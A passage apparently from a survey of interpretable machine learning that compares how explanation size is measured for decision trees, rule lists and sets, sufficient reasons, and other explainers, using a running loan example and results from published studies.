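| Poker hands | 52.9% | 55.0% | 1.80 | 4.30 |
| Mean of all 20 | 82.3% | 82.2% | 2.93 | 3.97 |

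SER-DT's average explanation size was no larger than CART's on any dataset, and it was at least 25% smaller on nine. The worst-case size fell less, from 5.19 to 4.69. On the credit-card data, SER-DT used about a third as many features per prediction as CART for the same accuracy.

SER-DT and CART have equal mean accuracy largely because SER-DT led by 7.3 percentage points on Sensorless. Over the other 19 datasets, SER-DT averaged 82.0% and CART 82.3%. Accuracy differed by more than a point on seven datasets, and CART was more accurate on four of them. SER-DT's loss in accuracy is small on average, but its three-point loss on letter recognition is not negligible when both trees already misclassify more than half of the letters.

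The factor controls this trade-off:

| Setting | Mean accuracy | Mean explanation size | Letter accuracy | Letter explanation size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 0.99 | 83.0% | 3.33 | 51.9% | 4.20 |
| Factor 0.97 | 82.3% | 2.93 | 44.9% | 3.34 |
| Factor 0.95 | 81.8% | 2.70 | 42.4% | 2.90 |
| Factor 0.90 | 81.1% | 2.45 | 40.1% | 2.59 |
| CART | 82.2% | 3.97 | 47.9% | 5.50 |

With the factor set to 0.99, SER-DT beat CART on letter recognition in both accuracy and explanation size, so its loss at 0.97 comes from the setting, not the method. Souza and colleagues recommend values from 0.95 to 0.99. They chose 0.97 after plotting test accuracy for a range of factors, which may have slightly inflated SER-DT's results, though they used the same value for all 20 datasets.

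Ordinary pruning, which merges leaves when doing so doesn't reduce accuracy on held-out cases, removes some of CART's long explanations. After pruning both kinds of tree, the mean explanation size was 3.29 for CART and 2.57 for SER-DT, with accuracies of 82.0% and 82.1%. CART's explanation size fell from 4.29 to 2.38 on the credit-card data, and from 4.63 to 1.15 on the Polish bankruptcies, below the pruned SER-DT tree's 1.45. The pruned comparison is fairer for anyone who would prune a tree before showing it to people, and SER-DT still has the smaller mean explanation size, though by a smaller margin than before pruning.

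Removing the depth limit widened the gap to 6.68 against 4.49. On the credit-card data, CART's explanations then grew to an average of 13 features per path, while its accuracy dropped to 72.5%, nearly ten points below the tree limited to depth 6.

SER-DT's theoretical guarantee does not seem to explain why it works well in practice. EC2, an older algorithm with a similar guarantee for average depth, reached a mean accuracy of only 76.6% with an explanation size of 3.68.

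What counts as one feature also depends on how Souza and colleagues prepared the data. They turned each categorical feature into several yes/no features. A path that tests whether an applicant lives in the north and then whether they live in the south presumably counts as using two features, although a reader would see only one feature, region.

Souza, Cicalese and colleagues (2025) published a journal version under the same title in *Theoretical Computer Science*. Its abstract keeps the bounds on depth and explanation size and describes polynomial-time algorithms derived from them, but drops the comparison with CART.

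### Rule lists and unordered sets

A rule list needs a different count, because a rule applies only when the rules above it have failed. Yu and colleagues therefore charge each case for every condition down to the rule that decides it. If $|\pi_i|$ is the number of conditions in rule $i$, and rule $j$ is the first that applies, the explanation size is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{j} |\pi_i| + 1$$

The extra 1 is for the class. The applicant with an income of 40, no past default and debts of 5 reaches the final "else" of the loan rule list. The reader checks three conditions (past default, income and debt) and then reads the class, so the explanation size is 4. For an applicant with a past default, the reader stops at the first rule, so the explanation size is 2.

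In an unordered set, each rule is supposed to explain a prediction by itself. Yu and colleagues allow no default class, so the loan function needs rules for grants as well as refusals:

```
if past default, refuse
if income is below 50 and debt is above 10, refuse
if no past default and income is 50 or more, grant
if no past default and debt is 10 or less, grant
```

The size of a rule is its number of conditions plus 1 for the class, which makes 2, 3, 3 and 3 here. The definition then distinguishes three situations:

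- If all the rules that apply predict the same class, the explanation size is the average of their sizes. An applicant with a past default, an income of 40 and debts of 12 meets the first two rules, so the size is 2.5.
- If the rules that apply predict different classes, Yu and colleagues take the average for each class and add the averages together. Suppose the third rule left out past default and granted a loan to anyone with an income of 50 or more. A high earner with a past default would then meet one rule of size 2 for each class, for a total of 4.
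- If no rule applies, the explanation size is the size of the whole set, because showing that nothing applies means going through every rule.

The list is a smaller model than the set, but it gives the applicant with an income of 40 a longer explanation. This applicant meets only the last rule in the set and gets an explanation of size 3, compared with 4 from the list. The total size is 11 for the set and 7 for the list, which has one condition and one class in each of its first three lines and only a class in the closing "else".

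Yu and colleagues suggest that the count extends to trees through the path from root to leaf. If the class again adds 1, the applicant's four models compare like this:

| Model | Conditions on the route, plus the class | Distinct features |
|---|---|---|
| Tree A | 5 | 3 |
| Tree B | 4 | 3 |
| Rule list | 4 | 3 |
| Set of four rules | 3 | 2 |

Parts of this definition are disputable. When several rules agree, the bank needs to show only one, and it would presumably choose the shortest, so the minimum seems a better measure than the average. The count for lists is also too high when an earlier rule has several conditions. Suppose a different list began with a rule refusing anyone with an income below 50 and debts above 10. Income alone is enough to show that this rule doesn't apply to someone who earns 60, but the formula counts both conditions. *Learning Optimal Decision Sets and Lists with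 SAT*, a later journal article by Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, keeps the definition but adds that alternatives may exist.

Yu and colleagues measured both kinds of model on 71 public datasets. They used SAT solvers, programs that search for a way to satisfy a large set of logical constraints, to find the smallest possible models. They first required models to classify every training case correctly, and then allowed errors in exchange for a smaller size:

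| Models | Average size, lists | Average size, sets | Average explanation size, lists | Average explanation size, sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training errors | 9.1 | 23.3 | 7.0 | 3.3 |
| Errors allowed | 2.4 | 6.9 | 2.1 | 3.4 |

When the models made no training errors, the lists were less than half the size of the sets, but the lists' explanations were twice as long. The loan example showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. The averages don't all cover the same data, because the solvers could not finish every dataset within 30 minutes and finished different numbers of lists and sets. A direct comparison on individual datasets gave a similar result.

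The order reversed when the models could make errors, which surprised Yu and colleagues. This probably happened because the lists became so small. Under the penalty the researchers used, an extra condition or class was worth adding only if it corrected errors on at least 5% of the training cases. The smallest list that separates two groups of cases has a size of 3, with one condition and two classes. Since the average was 2.4, many of the lists must have predicted the same class for everyone. Such a list has an explanation size of 1 and explains nothing about the individual case. Sets can't use a default in this way, and for each case that a set leaves uncovered, the explanation size is defined as the full size of the set.

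### Thresholds and steps

Counting distinct features treats "income between 30 and 50" as no harder to understand than "income above 30". Tree A tests income twice on the applicant's path, but the second test doesn't increase the explanation size. Even ten tests of income would count as one feature.

This objection has a good answer when the reader gets a rule instead of a drawing of the tree, because all of a path's thresholds for one feature combine into a single range with at most two ends. For example, the tests "below 100", "below 80", "below 60" and "not below 30" reduce to "from 30 up to 60". An explanation with three numerical features therefore never contains more than six cut-offs. But someone who traces the path through the tree has to read all ten tests one at a time, so depth is the more accurate measure for that reader.

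A single range also may not reveal that a model is erratic. Suppose a tree grants loans to people with incomes from 30 up to 50, refuses those from 50 up to 55, and grants them again from 55. Every applicant has an explanation size of 1. Someone who earns 48 would learn from "income between 30 and 50" that the bank lends to people in that range, but not that a small pay rise would get them refused.

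Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction*, count decision steps instead. They argue that people usually inspect predictions one at a time, so the number of nodes on a path is a reasonable proxy for the effort this takes. Their method, MBNDT, keeps this number low by letting a node have three or four branches. For example, a node might split income into below 30, from 30 up to 50, and 50 or higher. In four steps, a tree with two-way splits can sort cases into at most 16 leaves, while one with four-way splits can sort them into as many as 256.

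MBNDT begins with a full tree and adjusts all of its features, thresholds and predictions together by gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks. Each branch has an adjustable weight that can suppress it if it isn't needed. After training, the method fixes one feature and one set of thresholds at every node and removes branches that no training case used. A new case that would have taken a removed branch goes to the nearest remaining one.

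Park and colleagues tested it on 21 two-class datasets, with a maximum tree depth of 4. They compared it with CART; SPLIT, which searches ahead for good combinations of tests; and GradTree, which trains two-way trees by gradient descent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Steps per prediction | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBNDT | 0.832 | 2.95 | 20.6 |
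| CART | 0.822 | 3.42 | 10.3 |
| GradTree | 0.762 | 3.30 | 11.5 |
| SPLIT | 0.790 | 2.54 | 6.1 |

MBNDT took about half a step less per prediction than CART and was slightly more accurate, but its trees had twice as many leaves. The difference in leaves was largest on a dataset of telescope readings, where MBNDT used 77 leaves with paths of 3.60 steps, and CART used about 15 leaves with paths of 3.98 steps. Park and colleagues describe this as a deliberate trade-off and recommend their method only where short paths matter more than a small tree.

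The saving may be smaller than it looks, because some steps are harder than others. A reader who takes the middle branch of a three-way income node has to compare the income with two thresholds, which CART would count as two tests. In an experiment that varied only the number of branches, going from two to three shortened paths from 3.22 steps to 3.12 and raised the number of leaves from 9.5 to 16.0. If even a tenth of the steps at three-way nodes involve a second threshold, the reader makes at least as many comparisons as with two-way nodes.

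Park and colleagues acknowledge that neither path length nor the number of leaves establishes that people can understand a tree. They suggest that future work also count distinct features and thresholds and run studies with people. Counting thresholds would distinguish the two loan trees for the applicant with an income of 40. Both trees use three features for this applicant, but tree A uses three thresholds (30 and 50 for income, 10 for debt) and tree B uses two.

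## The shortest sufficient reason, and why tree paths exceed it

For the applicant with an income of 40, no past default and debts of 5, explanation size counts income in both loan trees, although this applicant would get the loan at any income. Income is on the path only because the trees use it to decide other applications. An alternative measure therefore counts only the features needed to guarantee the decision.

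### Sufficient reasons

Let $x_i$ be the value of feature $i$ in case $x$. A set $S$ of features is sufficient for the prediction $b(x)$ if every possible case $z$ that matches $x$ on those features gets the same class:

$$\forall z:\quad \big(z_i = x_i \text{ for all } i \in S\big) \;\Rightarrow\; b(z) = b(x)$$

The sufficient reasons introduced earlier are the subset-minimal sufficient sets, meaning that removing any feature makes them insufficient. To check this, a program only has to try removing each feature on its own. Adding features never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so if removing several features left a sufficient set, removing just one of them would too.

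A subset-minimal reason isn't always the smallest one. Suppose an applicant has a past default, an income of 40 and debts of 12. The past default guarantees a refusal by itself. The income and debts together also guarantee it, because any applicant with an income below 50 and debts above 10 is refused. Neither set would still guarantee a refusal if it lost a feature, so both are sufficient reasons, but the first has one feature and the second has two. As noted earlier, only the smallest reason is hard for a program to find.

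The applicant with debts of 5 has only one sufficient reason, which consists of past default and debt. This gives a third measure of the same explanation:

| Measure | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on the path | 4 | 3 |
| Distinct features on the path | 3 | 3 |
| Features in the sufficient reason | 2 | 2 |

Income is redundant on both paths. Six of the seven paths in tree A and two of the four in tree B have at least one redundant feature. With the mix of applicants used earlier, paths average 2.4 features in tree A and 2.2 in tree B, while the smallest sufficient reasons average 1.8.

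Every tree for the loan function has a redundant feature on some path, even Tree B, which is the smallest. Loans have two kinds of sufficient reason: no past default with an income of 50 or more, and no past default with debts of at most 10. If no path had a redundant feature, some paths would grant loans based only on past default and income, and others based only on past default and debt. An applicant with no past default who earns 60 and owes 5 would then belong on two paths, but a tree gives each applicant exactly one.

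Izza and colleagues prove more generally that a tree is free of redundancy only if its function can be written as a set of sufficient reasons that cover every case and never overlap. They argue that few functions learned from data will meet this condition.

### The argument against tree paths

Their case against calling trees interpretable has three steps:

1. People call decision trees interpretable because the path that a case follows explains its prediction, and paths are short.
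2. A path can have arbitrarily many more features than a sufficient reason for the same prediction.
3. If interpretability means that explanations are succinct, trees should therefore not be called interpretable.

*On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) traces the common view that decision trees are interpretable to the statistician Leo Breiman, who wrote that "On interpretability, trees rate an A+." But people usually call a path short because it uses few of the features in the dataset, so a path that uses 6 features out of 100 counts as short even if 2 of the 6 would have been enough to determine the prediction.

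The second step has a simple proof. Suppose a clinic flags a patient who has at least one of $m$ warning signs:

$$f(x_1, \dots, x_m) = x_1 \lor x_2 \lor \dots \lor x_m$$

A tree for this function has to test some sign first. If the patient has that sign, the tree can flag them immediately. If not, it has to compute the same function on the remaining $m - 1$ signs. This repeats until one sign is left, so the tree has a path on which the first $m - 1$ answers are "no" and the last is "yes". This path contains $m$ features, but the last sign alone guarantees the flag, so the path is $m$ times as long as the shortest sufficient reason, and $m$ can be any number. Every tree for the function has such a path, whatever the order of its tests, so no algorithm for growing trees, including SER-DT, can avoid it.

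The proof concerns one path, and how much that path matters depends on how common the signs are among patients. If each sign were present in half of patients, independently of the others, the average patient would face fewer than two tests. But warning signs are usually rare. With 20 equally rare signs, most flagged patients have exactly one, and they go through an average of 10.5 tests when one would be enough. Patients without any signs go through all 20 tests, but none of these is redundant, because ruling out a flag requires all 20 answers.

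The third step is conditional, and Izza and colleagues don't recommend abandoning trees. They conclude that a program should explain a tree's predictions with sufficient reasons, and that trees are better justified by how easy these reasons are to compute than by how short the trees' paths are.

### Dropping features one at a time

The algorithm of Izza and colleagues starts with the features on the path and tries to free each one in turn, letting it take any value. After freeing a feature, it searches the tree from the root. It follows every branch at a test of a free feature, but only branches compatible with the path at any other test. If it reaches a leaf with a different class, the feature is necessary and the algorithm fixes it again. Otherwise the feature stays free for the rest of the procedure.

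For the applicant with an income of 40 in tree A, it works like this:

1. **Income.** The program follows both branches at the root. On the left, having no past default and low debts leads to a grant. On the right, having no past default leads to the second income test, and both of its branches also end in a grant. The program finds no refusal, so income stays free.
2. **Past default.** On the left branch, a past default leads to a refusal, so this feature is necessary.
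3. **Debt.** On the left branch, an applicant with no past default and debts above 10 gets a refusal, so this feature is necessary too.

The result is "no past default and debts of at most 10". Each search visits a node at most once, so the running time is proportional to the number of nodes times the number of features.

Sufficient reasons are closely related to counterfactuals. The refused applicant with an income of 40, no past default and debts of 12 could get the loan by changing either income or debt. A sufficient reason for the refusal has to rule out both changes, so it must include both features. Izza and colleagues prove that a sufficient reason is always a minimal set of features that includes at least one from every minimal set of changes that would reverse the prediction.

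The wording of this applicant's reason depends on the tree. The algorithm drops features but keeps the ranges on the path, so in tree A it returns "income from 30 up to 50 and debts above 10". Any income below 50 would have had the same effect, and tree B's version correctly has "income below 50". Both versions have two features, but someone who reads the first might think that the bank treats people with incomes below 30 differently. Izza and colleagues leave widening the ranges to future work.

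### Redundancy in learned and published trees

Izza and colleagues measured how common redundancy is in trees grown with two programs, ITI and IAI. ITI is an older tree learner, which they ran with pruning. IAI is a commercial product that searches for optimal trees, which its vendor advertises as interpretable, and they limited it to depth 6. The table gives results for some of their datasets. "Redundant" is the share of paths with at least one redundant feature, and "excess" is the average share of features that the algorithm could drop from those paths.

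| Dataset | IAI paths | Redundant | Excess | ITI paths | Redundant | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (incomes) | 42 | 33% | 25% | 255 | 75% | 22% |
| Car (car ratings) | 22 | 86% | 45% | 29 | 65% | 30% |
| Mushroom | 20 | 80% | 24% | 12 | 50% | 25% |
| Spambase (spam emails) | 32 | 37% | 19% | 72 | 76% | 25% |
| Spect (heart scans) | 23 | 60% | 35% | 8 | 87% | 65% |
| Letter (letter recognition) | 64 | 1% | 20% | 2,429 | 6% | 9% |
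| Splice (DNA) | 4 | 0% | – | 89 | 0% | – |

These figures come from the 2020 paper by Izza and colleagues, because the ITI table in the 2022 paper repeats the IAI numbers by mistake. On average across all the datasets, 32.1% of paths were redundant with IAI and 46.9% with ITI. The 2020 paper gives these averages for 80 datasets, and the 2022 paper gives the same ones for 67. Of the 30 datasets with published figures, only three had no redundant paths with IAI, and one had none with ITI.

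Redundancy is therefore common, but it is small on most paths. An IAI path has at most six tests, and the excess on redundant paths was typically 20% to 25%, so the algorithm usually removes about one feature, far fewer than the proof shows is possible.

Deep trees can have long paths, which can be shortened more. In an ITI tree of depth 48 for thyroid disease, Izza and colleagues reduced a path of length 40 to reasons with five or six features. The thyroid data have 21 features, so the path must test some of them more than once, which accounts for part of the reduction. In a tree for traffic accidents, a path of length 48 had a reason with nine features.

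Computing a reason takes little time. IAI took an average of 70 seconds to learn a tree, and removing the redundancy took 0.06 seconds. For ITI, removing the redundancy took longer than learning the tree, but still only 0.29 seconds on average, compared with 0.1 seconds for learning.

Izza and colleagues also checked 24 trees printed in textbooks, surveys and research papers, and every one had at least one redundant path. One textbook's tree predicts whether someone will read or skip a text. It predicts "skip" for long texts and "read" for short texts that start a new thread. For short follow-ups, it predicts "read" if the author is known and "skip" if not. The path for a short follow-up by a known author has three features, but being short and having a known author is enough, because the tree would also predict "read" if the text started a new thread. Because the 24 trees are a selection,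 they show that redundancy is easy to find in teaching examples, but not how common it is.

Minimising the number of leaves does not remove redundancy, as tree B illustrates. Redundancy also remains in optimal sparse trees, which a search program has proved to have the best balance of accuracy and number of leaves. Izza and colleagues took four such trees from papers by the developers of OSDT and GOSDT, and found that between 55% and 75% of the paths in each tree were redundant. On one path in a tree for tic-tac-toe positions, the algorithm could drop three of the five features. In trees from BinOCT, another method for optimal trees, the share of redundant paths ranged from 28% to 75%.

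### Reasons that hold with high probability

Some sufficient reasons are themselves long. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees*, shorten them further by accepting a small risk that the prediction will change. Instead of a guarantee, a set $S$ has to meet a threshold $\delta$, such as 0.95:

$$\Pr\big(b(z) = b(x) \;\big|\; z_i = x_i \text{ for all } i \in S\big) \;\ge\; \delta$$

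The probability on the left is the set's precision. A sufficient reason has a precision of 1. Precision is easy to compute for a tree because each case belongs to exactly one leaf. For each leaf with the right class, a program multiplies together the numbers of values that the features can still take, then adds up these products.

Suppose again that half of applicants have a past default, half have incomes below 50 and half have debts above 10, all independently. For the applicant with an income of 40 and debts of 5, "no past default" has a precision of 0.75, since applicants without a default get a loan unless they have both low income and high debts. "Debts of at most 10" has a precision of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.75, the bank could give "no past default" as the whole explanation, while at 0.9 it would need both features.

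Fixing another of the applicant's features can lower the precision, whereas a set of features that fully guarantees the decision still does so when more are added. For the applicant refused with an income of 40, no past default and debts of 12, the probability of a refusal is 0.625 with no features fixed, but 0.25 with only "no past default" fixed. An algorithm that drops one feature at a time can therefore stop before it reaches a subset-minimal set. This rarely happened in the experiments, where at least 96% of the quick algorithm's results were subset-minimal on every dataset.

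Izza and colleagues tested the method on IAI trees with a maximum depth of 16. The next table covers only cases whose full sufficient reason has more than seven features, which they consider too many for people to take in. It gives average numbers of features for the smallest sets that meet each threshold:

| Dataset | Path length | Full guarantee | Threshold 0.95 | Threshold 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
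| Spambase | 11.1 | 10.0 | 5.1 | 3.1 |
| Adult | 12.3 | 8.2 | 7.3 | 6.4 |
| Soybean | 9.9 | 8.6 | 8.5 | 7.9 |
| Letter | 12.7 | 8.9 | 8.7 | 8.4 |

For 254 spambase emails, a threshold of 0.95 cut the explanation from ten features to five. This result is unusual, because the threshold removed almost no features on the letter recognition and soybean disease datasets.

The calculation also assumes that features are independent and that all their values are equally likely. A precision of 0.95 on spambase therefore describes the model's behaviour across all combinations of feature values, and the precision on real emails could be quite different. In the loan example, if only 2% of applicants had a past default, "debts of at most 10" would have a precision of 0.98, and the bank could leave the past default out of its explanation even though it automatically disqualifies people.

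### Different trees with the same predictions

Loan trees A and B have different paths but identical sufficient reasons. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) calls such trees predictively equivalent and replaces them with a single formula. The method first writes each class as a list of alternatives, one for each path that leads to it. It then simplifies each list with the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a technique for shortening logical formulas. Either loan tree yields the unordered set of four rules from the previous section, two for grants and two for refusals.

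McTavish and colleagues prove that no alternative in such a formula contains a redundant condition. The formula therefore avoids the redundancy in tree paths for the whole tree at once, rather than for one prediction at a time.

The formula may not list every sufficient reason. In one example, a tree has three minimal sets of conditions for a positive prediction, but the shortest formula covers every case with only two of them. A longer version, the Blake canonical form, lists all three.

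Equivalent trees are very common. For four datasets, McTavish and colleagues listed every tree of depth at most 3 that was nearly as good as the best one. On the COMPAS data, there were on average 12,785 such trees but only 2,135 different functions. On the other three datasets, the number of different functions was between 8% and 20% of the number of trees. Much of the duplication was trivial, such as a final test that leads to the same class either way, but among the trees without such tests the figure was still only about 40% to 60%. When a learning algorithm returns one of these trees, the paths, and therefore the path explanations, are partly arbitrary.

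The formula is also useful when data are missing. If the bank doesn't know an applicant's income, a clerk using tree A can't get past the root, but the clerk can still use the formula to approve a loan for someone with no past default and low debts. In an experiment that deleted each value with a probability of 50%, formulas gave a definite prediction for 2.4 to 3.9 times as many cases as tree paths did.

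Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, accept the aim but criticise the method. They show that for some trees the simplification takes time and memory that grow exponentially with the size of the tree. It can also make two equivalent trees look different, because a function may have several shortest formulas and the program might not choose the same one each time. They prove that fast algorithms can compare trees, find reasons and handle missing values without the formula.

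A newer method, from *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence* (McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026), also avoids the formula. It keeps a list of inputs on which the trees collected so far disagree. A new tree needs an exact comparison with at most one earlier tree, the one that gives the same answers on those inputs. The method can also replace a tree with an equivalent one that has the fewest leaves possible within a depth limit. This would turn tree A into tree B, which still has two redundant paths. The paper calls the conditions on any path a "sufficient reason", even if some are unnecessary, which conflicts with the definition given here.

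### What a shortened reason leaves out

An applicant can check a path by following it. A sufficient reason is harder to check because it is a claim about everyone who shares the stated features. To confirm that income doesn't affect the decision for the applicant with debts of 5, a reader has to check that all four refusal leaves in tree A require either a past default or debts above 10. This is easy with four leaves but impractical with thousands.

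A program can do the check in a fraction of a second, but then the applicant has to trust the program, even though the point of using a tree was to let people see how it works. The formula of McTavish and colleagues partly solves this, since a reader can see all the conditions for a grant or a refusal together. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev note that such a formula need never be larger than the tree. But the formula doesn't show how the bank reached its decision. If the applicant wants to know which questions the bank asked, "we asked about your income, but it made no difference" is a more accurate answer than one that leaves income out.

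A prediction can also have many sufficient reasons, but only one path. In a tree for insurance customers, Izza and colleagues found that one path of length 10 had 39 sufficient reasons, each with two to four features. A bank that can choose among several reasons may choose a misleading one. It could give "past default" as the reason to the applicant with a past default, an income of 40 and debts of 12. That reason is true and as short as possible, but even if the default were removed from the record, the bank would still refuse the loan because of the income and debts.

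Izza and colleagues address this in two ways. They consider only reasons that use features on the path, which reduces the number of candidates, and they provide an algorithm that lists all of them. Restricting reasons to the path doesn't help this applicant, because tree B tests only for a past default, so the restriction leaves out the other reason. Listing all the reasons does help, but the list can grow exponentially, and 39 short reasons take longer to read than the path they replace.

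Finally, the guarantee covers every combination of feature values, including ones that never occur. If everyone with a past default has debts above 10, low debts are enough to predict a loan for any real applicant. The definition still requires "no past default", because an imaginary applicant could have both a past default and low debts. Including impossible cases like this can make a reason longer than it needs to be, though it can't make the reason false.

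Izza and colleagues allow for this too. One version of their algorithm accepts rules that exclude impossible cases, such as "if past default, then debt is above 10", and it stays fast as long as the rules have a simple if-then form. Somebody has to supply the rules, and if a rule has exceptions, the guarantee is false for the applicants who don't fit it.

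## Comparing decision trees with other explainers

The comparisons so far have mostly been between different trees, or between rule lists and rule sets. Trees can also be compared with weighted rules, additive models, past cases and lists of important words. These explanations have different kinds of parts, so their ranking depends even more on what a researcher chooses to count.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

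A comparison by size needs four things:

- **The same task.** Both explainers work on the same data and, if they produce surrogates, on the same black box.
- **Equal accuracy or fidelity.** Otherwise the smaller explanation may be small only because it leaves more out. The alternative is to report size at every level of accuracy or fidelity.
- **One stated unit.**
- **One scope.** The researcher decides before seeing the results whether to measure the whole model or the explanation of a single prediction.

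Suppose a bank can explain its neural network with either a surrogate tree or a set of scoring rules. Each scoring rule adds or subtracts points when its conditions hold, and the total decides whether the loan is approved, so a reader has to check every rule for every applicant. The numbers below are invented. Each later row changes one thing from the first.

| What the researcher measures | Tree | Scoring rules |
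|---|---|---|
| Tests or conditions in the whole model, at 90% fidelity | 15 | 12 |
| The same, at 80% fidelity | 3 | 6 |
| The same as the first row, for one applicant | 4 | 12 |
| The same as the first row, counting different features | 5 | 8 |
| The same as the first row, for another bank's network | 7 | 9 |

The scoring rules are smaller in the first row and larger in all the others. A researcher who picked a row after seeing the numbers could report either result.

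Equal fidelity is the hardest condition to meet, because two explainers' explanations rarely match the black box equally often. Plotting explanation size against fidelity for each explainer avoids this problem. If one curve is lower throughout, that explainer gives smaller explanations at any fidelity. If the curves cross, as the first two rows imply, which explainer gives smaller explanations depends on how much fidelity the reader needs.

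### Whole models and single predictions

The choice of scope changes the result in *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning* (Paulino-Passos and Toni, 2023), which compares decision trees with a method that decides new cases by arguing from past ones. The method starts from a presumed outcome and ignores any past case that has a feature the new case lacks. A remaining case with the opposite outcome is an objection to the presumed one, a more specific case can defeat that objection, and so on. The presumed outcome stands if every objection to it fails.

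Suppose a bank presumes that it will grant a loan and has two refusals on record, one for an applicant with a past default and one for an applicant with a low income and high debts. The applicant with an income of 40 and debts of 5 has no past default and no high debts, so both refusals are irrelevant and the bank grants the loan. This model has three nodes (the presumption and the two refusals), while loan tree B has seven. But the explanation for this applicant has to answer both refusals, so it takes five nodes (the presumption, the two refusals and a reply to each), while tree B needs only three tests.

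Paulino-Passos and Toni used two datasets, one of 6,172 defendants with COMPAS scores and one of 2,000 simulated claims for a benefit that pays for visits to a spouse in hospital. They trained a decision tree on each dataset and used the tree's tests as the yes/no features of the past cases. The table gives averages over five splits of the data. The last column in each group shows results for a more compact variant of the argument method.

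| Measure | COMPAS: tree | Argument | Compact | Benefit: tree | Argument | Compact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 66.3% | 66.3% | 99.6% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| Nodes in the model | 143.0 | 12.6 | 8.2 | 11.0 | 7.8 | 4.6 |
| Nodes in one explanation | 6.2 | 11.9 | 6.1 | 4.2 | 8.1 | 5.1 |
| Different nodes in one explanation | 6.2 | 7.9 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Depth of one explanation | 6.2 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 3.9 |

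By the paper's figures, the two argument methods reduced model size by 29.1% and 58.8% on the benefit data, and by more than 90% on the COMPAS data. Single explanations became shallower but wider, and with the basic method they had almost twice as many nodes as tree paths did. According to the paper's text, they have considerably fewer distinct nodes than tree paths, but in its figures they have more on both datasets (7.9 against 6.2, and 5.1 against 4.2). Only the compact variant on COMPAS had fewer, by 0.2.

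The accuracies are close enough for a reasonable comparison, but the COMPAS trees are easy to beat on size. They averaged 143 nodes with a standard deviation of 184.9, so some were far larger than others. Paulino-Passos and Toni chose each tree's depth and number of leaves for accuracy alone, so a tree could add many nodes for a tiny gain in accuracy. The comparison on the benefit data, where every tree had 11 nodes, is more reliable.

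The units also differ, since a node in a tree tests one feature, while a node in an argument is a past case that may have several. Paulino-Passos and Toni count this as an advantage, because the reader also learns from each node what would have happened to someone exactly like the past case. But eight past cases can take much longer to read than eight tests.

An additive model has one curve per feature and makes a prediction by adding up the contributions from all the curves. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (Upadhya and Cohen, 2025) argues in an appendix that explaining a single prediction therefore takes as large an explanation as explaining the whole model, because every curve contributes to every prediction. A decision tree of depth $d$ can have up to $2^d - 1$ tests, but each prediction uses at most $d$ of them.

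An additive model can be smaller than a decision tree as a whole but larger for a single prediction. With 20 features and two classes, an additive model has 20 curves, and each prediction uses all of them. A full tree of depth 6 has 63 tests, but each prediction uses only 6. With more than two classes, an additive model usually needs a separate curve for each combination of feature and class, so 20 features and seven classes would take 140 curves.

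Upadhya and Cohen conclude that decision trees and additive models are not directly comparable, and they leave additive models out of their experiments. That seems too cautious. An additive model limited to six features would explain each prediction with six contributions, and a researcher could compare its accuracy with that of a tree of depth 6. Choosing a unit for explanation size is harder, because an additive model's curve for a feature contains the feature's effect at every value, but someone who wants to understand a single prediction needs only one number from it.

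Comparing decision trees by depth can be misleading when their nodes differ in complexity. One method replaces the threshold at each node with a curve that can send several separate ranges of a feature down the same branch. On 26 datasets, its trees reached an average accuracy of 86.2% at depth 6, compared with 85.1% for CART at the same depth. But its nodes can be more complex than CART's. In one of its trees, three of the nodes would each take at least three more ordinary tests to reproduce.

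A theorem in the paper shows how much smaller a tree with curved nodes can be than an ordinary tree. If the class switches each time $\cos(2\pi\omega x)$ changes sign as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, one curved node is enough for any $\omega$. The theorem gives a lower bound of $\omega + 1$ tests for an ordinary tree, which actually needs $2\omega$ because the cosine crosses zero $2\omega$ times. For $\omega = 10$, the curved tree has one node and the ordinary tree has 20 tests, although someone reading the curve still sees all 20 changes. For a single prediction, the curve reduces to one range, such as "four or five words in the title", so the reduction in size is more convincing for single predictions than for whole models.

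### Shorter rules at the cost of accuracy

A random forest usually has a hundred trees or more, so nobody can read it as a whole. Dedja, Nakano and colleagues (2022), in *BELLATREX*, explain each of its predictions with one, two or three of the paths that the case follows. Their method takes a forest of 100 trees and works as follows:

1. Keep the 20, 50 or 80 trees whose predictions for this case are closest to the forest's.
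2. Describe each tree's path by how often it tests each feature, with more weight on tests near the root.
3. Compress these descriptions into a few dimensions, if that helps, and sort the paths into one to three clusters.
4. Show the path closest to the centre of each cluster, and average the paths' predictions, weighted by the size of the clusters.

The method tries 27 combinations of settings for each case and keeps the one whose prediction is closest to the forest's. This makes fidelity look better than it is, because one of the 27 averages may be close to the forest's output by chance, even if the paths behind it aren't typical of how the forest made its prediction.

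Dedja and colleagues measured size as the total number of tests in the rules that a person sees for one prediction. The table gives averages over 24 two-class datasets, most of them medical. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Method | AUROC | Tests shown |
|---|---|---|
| BELLATREX | 0.847 | 8.62 |
| SIRUS | 0.816 | 11.83 |
| Tree with shrinkage | 0.789 | 4.34 |
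| Single tree | 0.778 | 4.44 |
| C443 | 0.778 | 15.17 |
| RuleCOSI+ | 0.750 | 6.00 |

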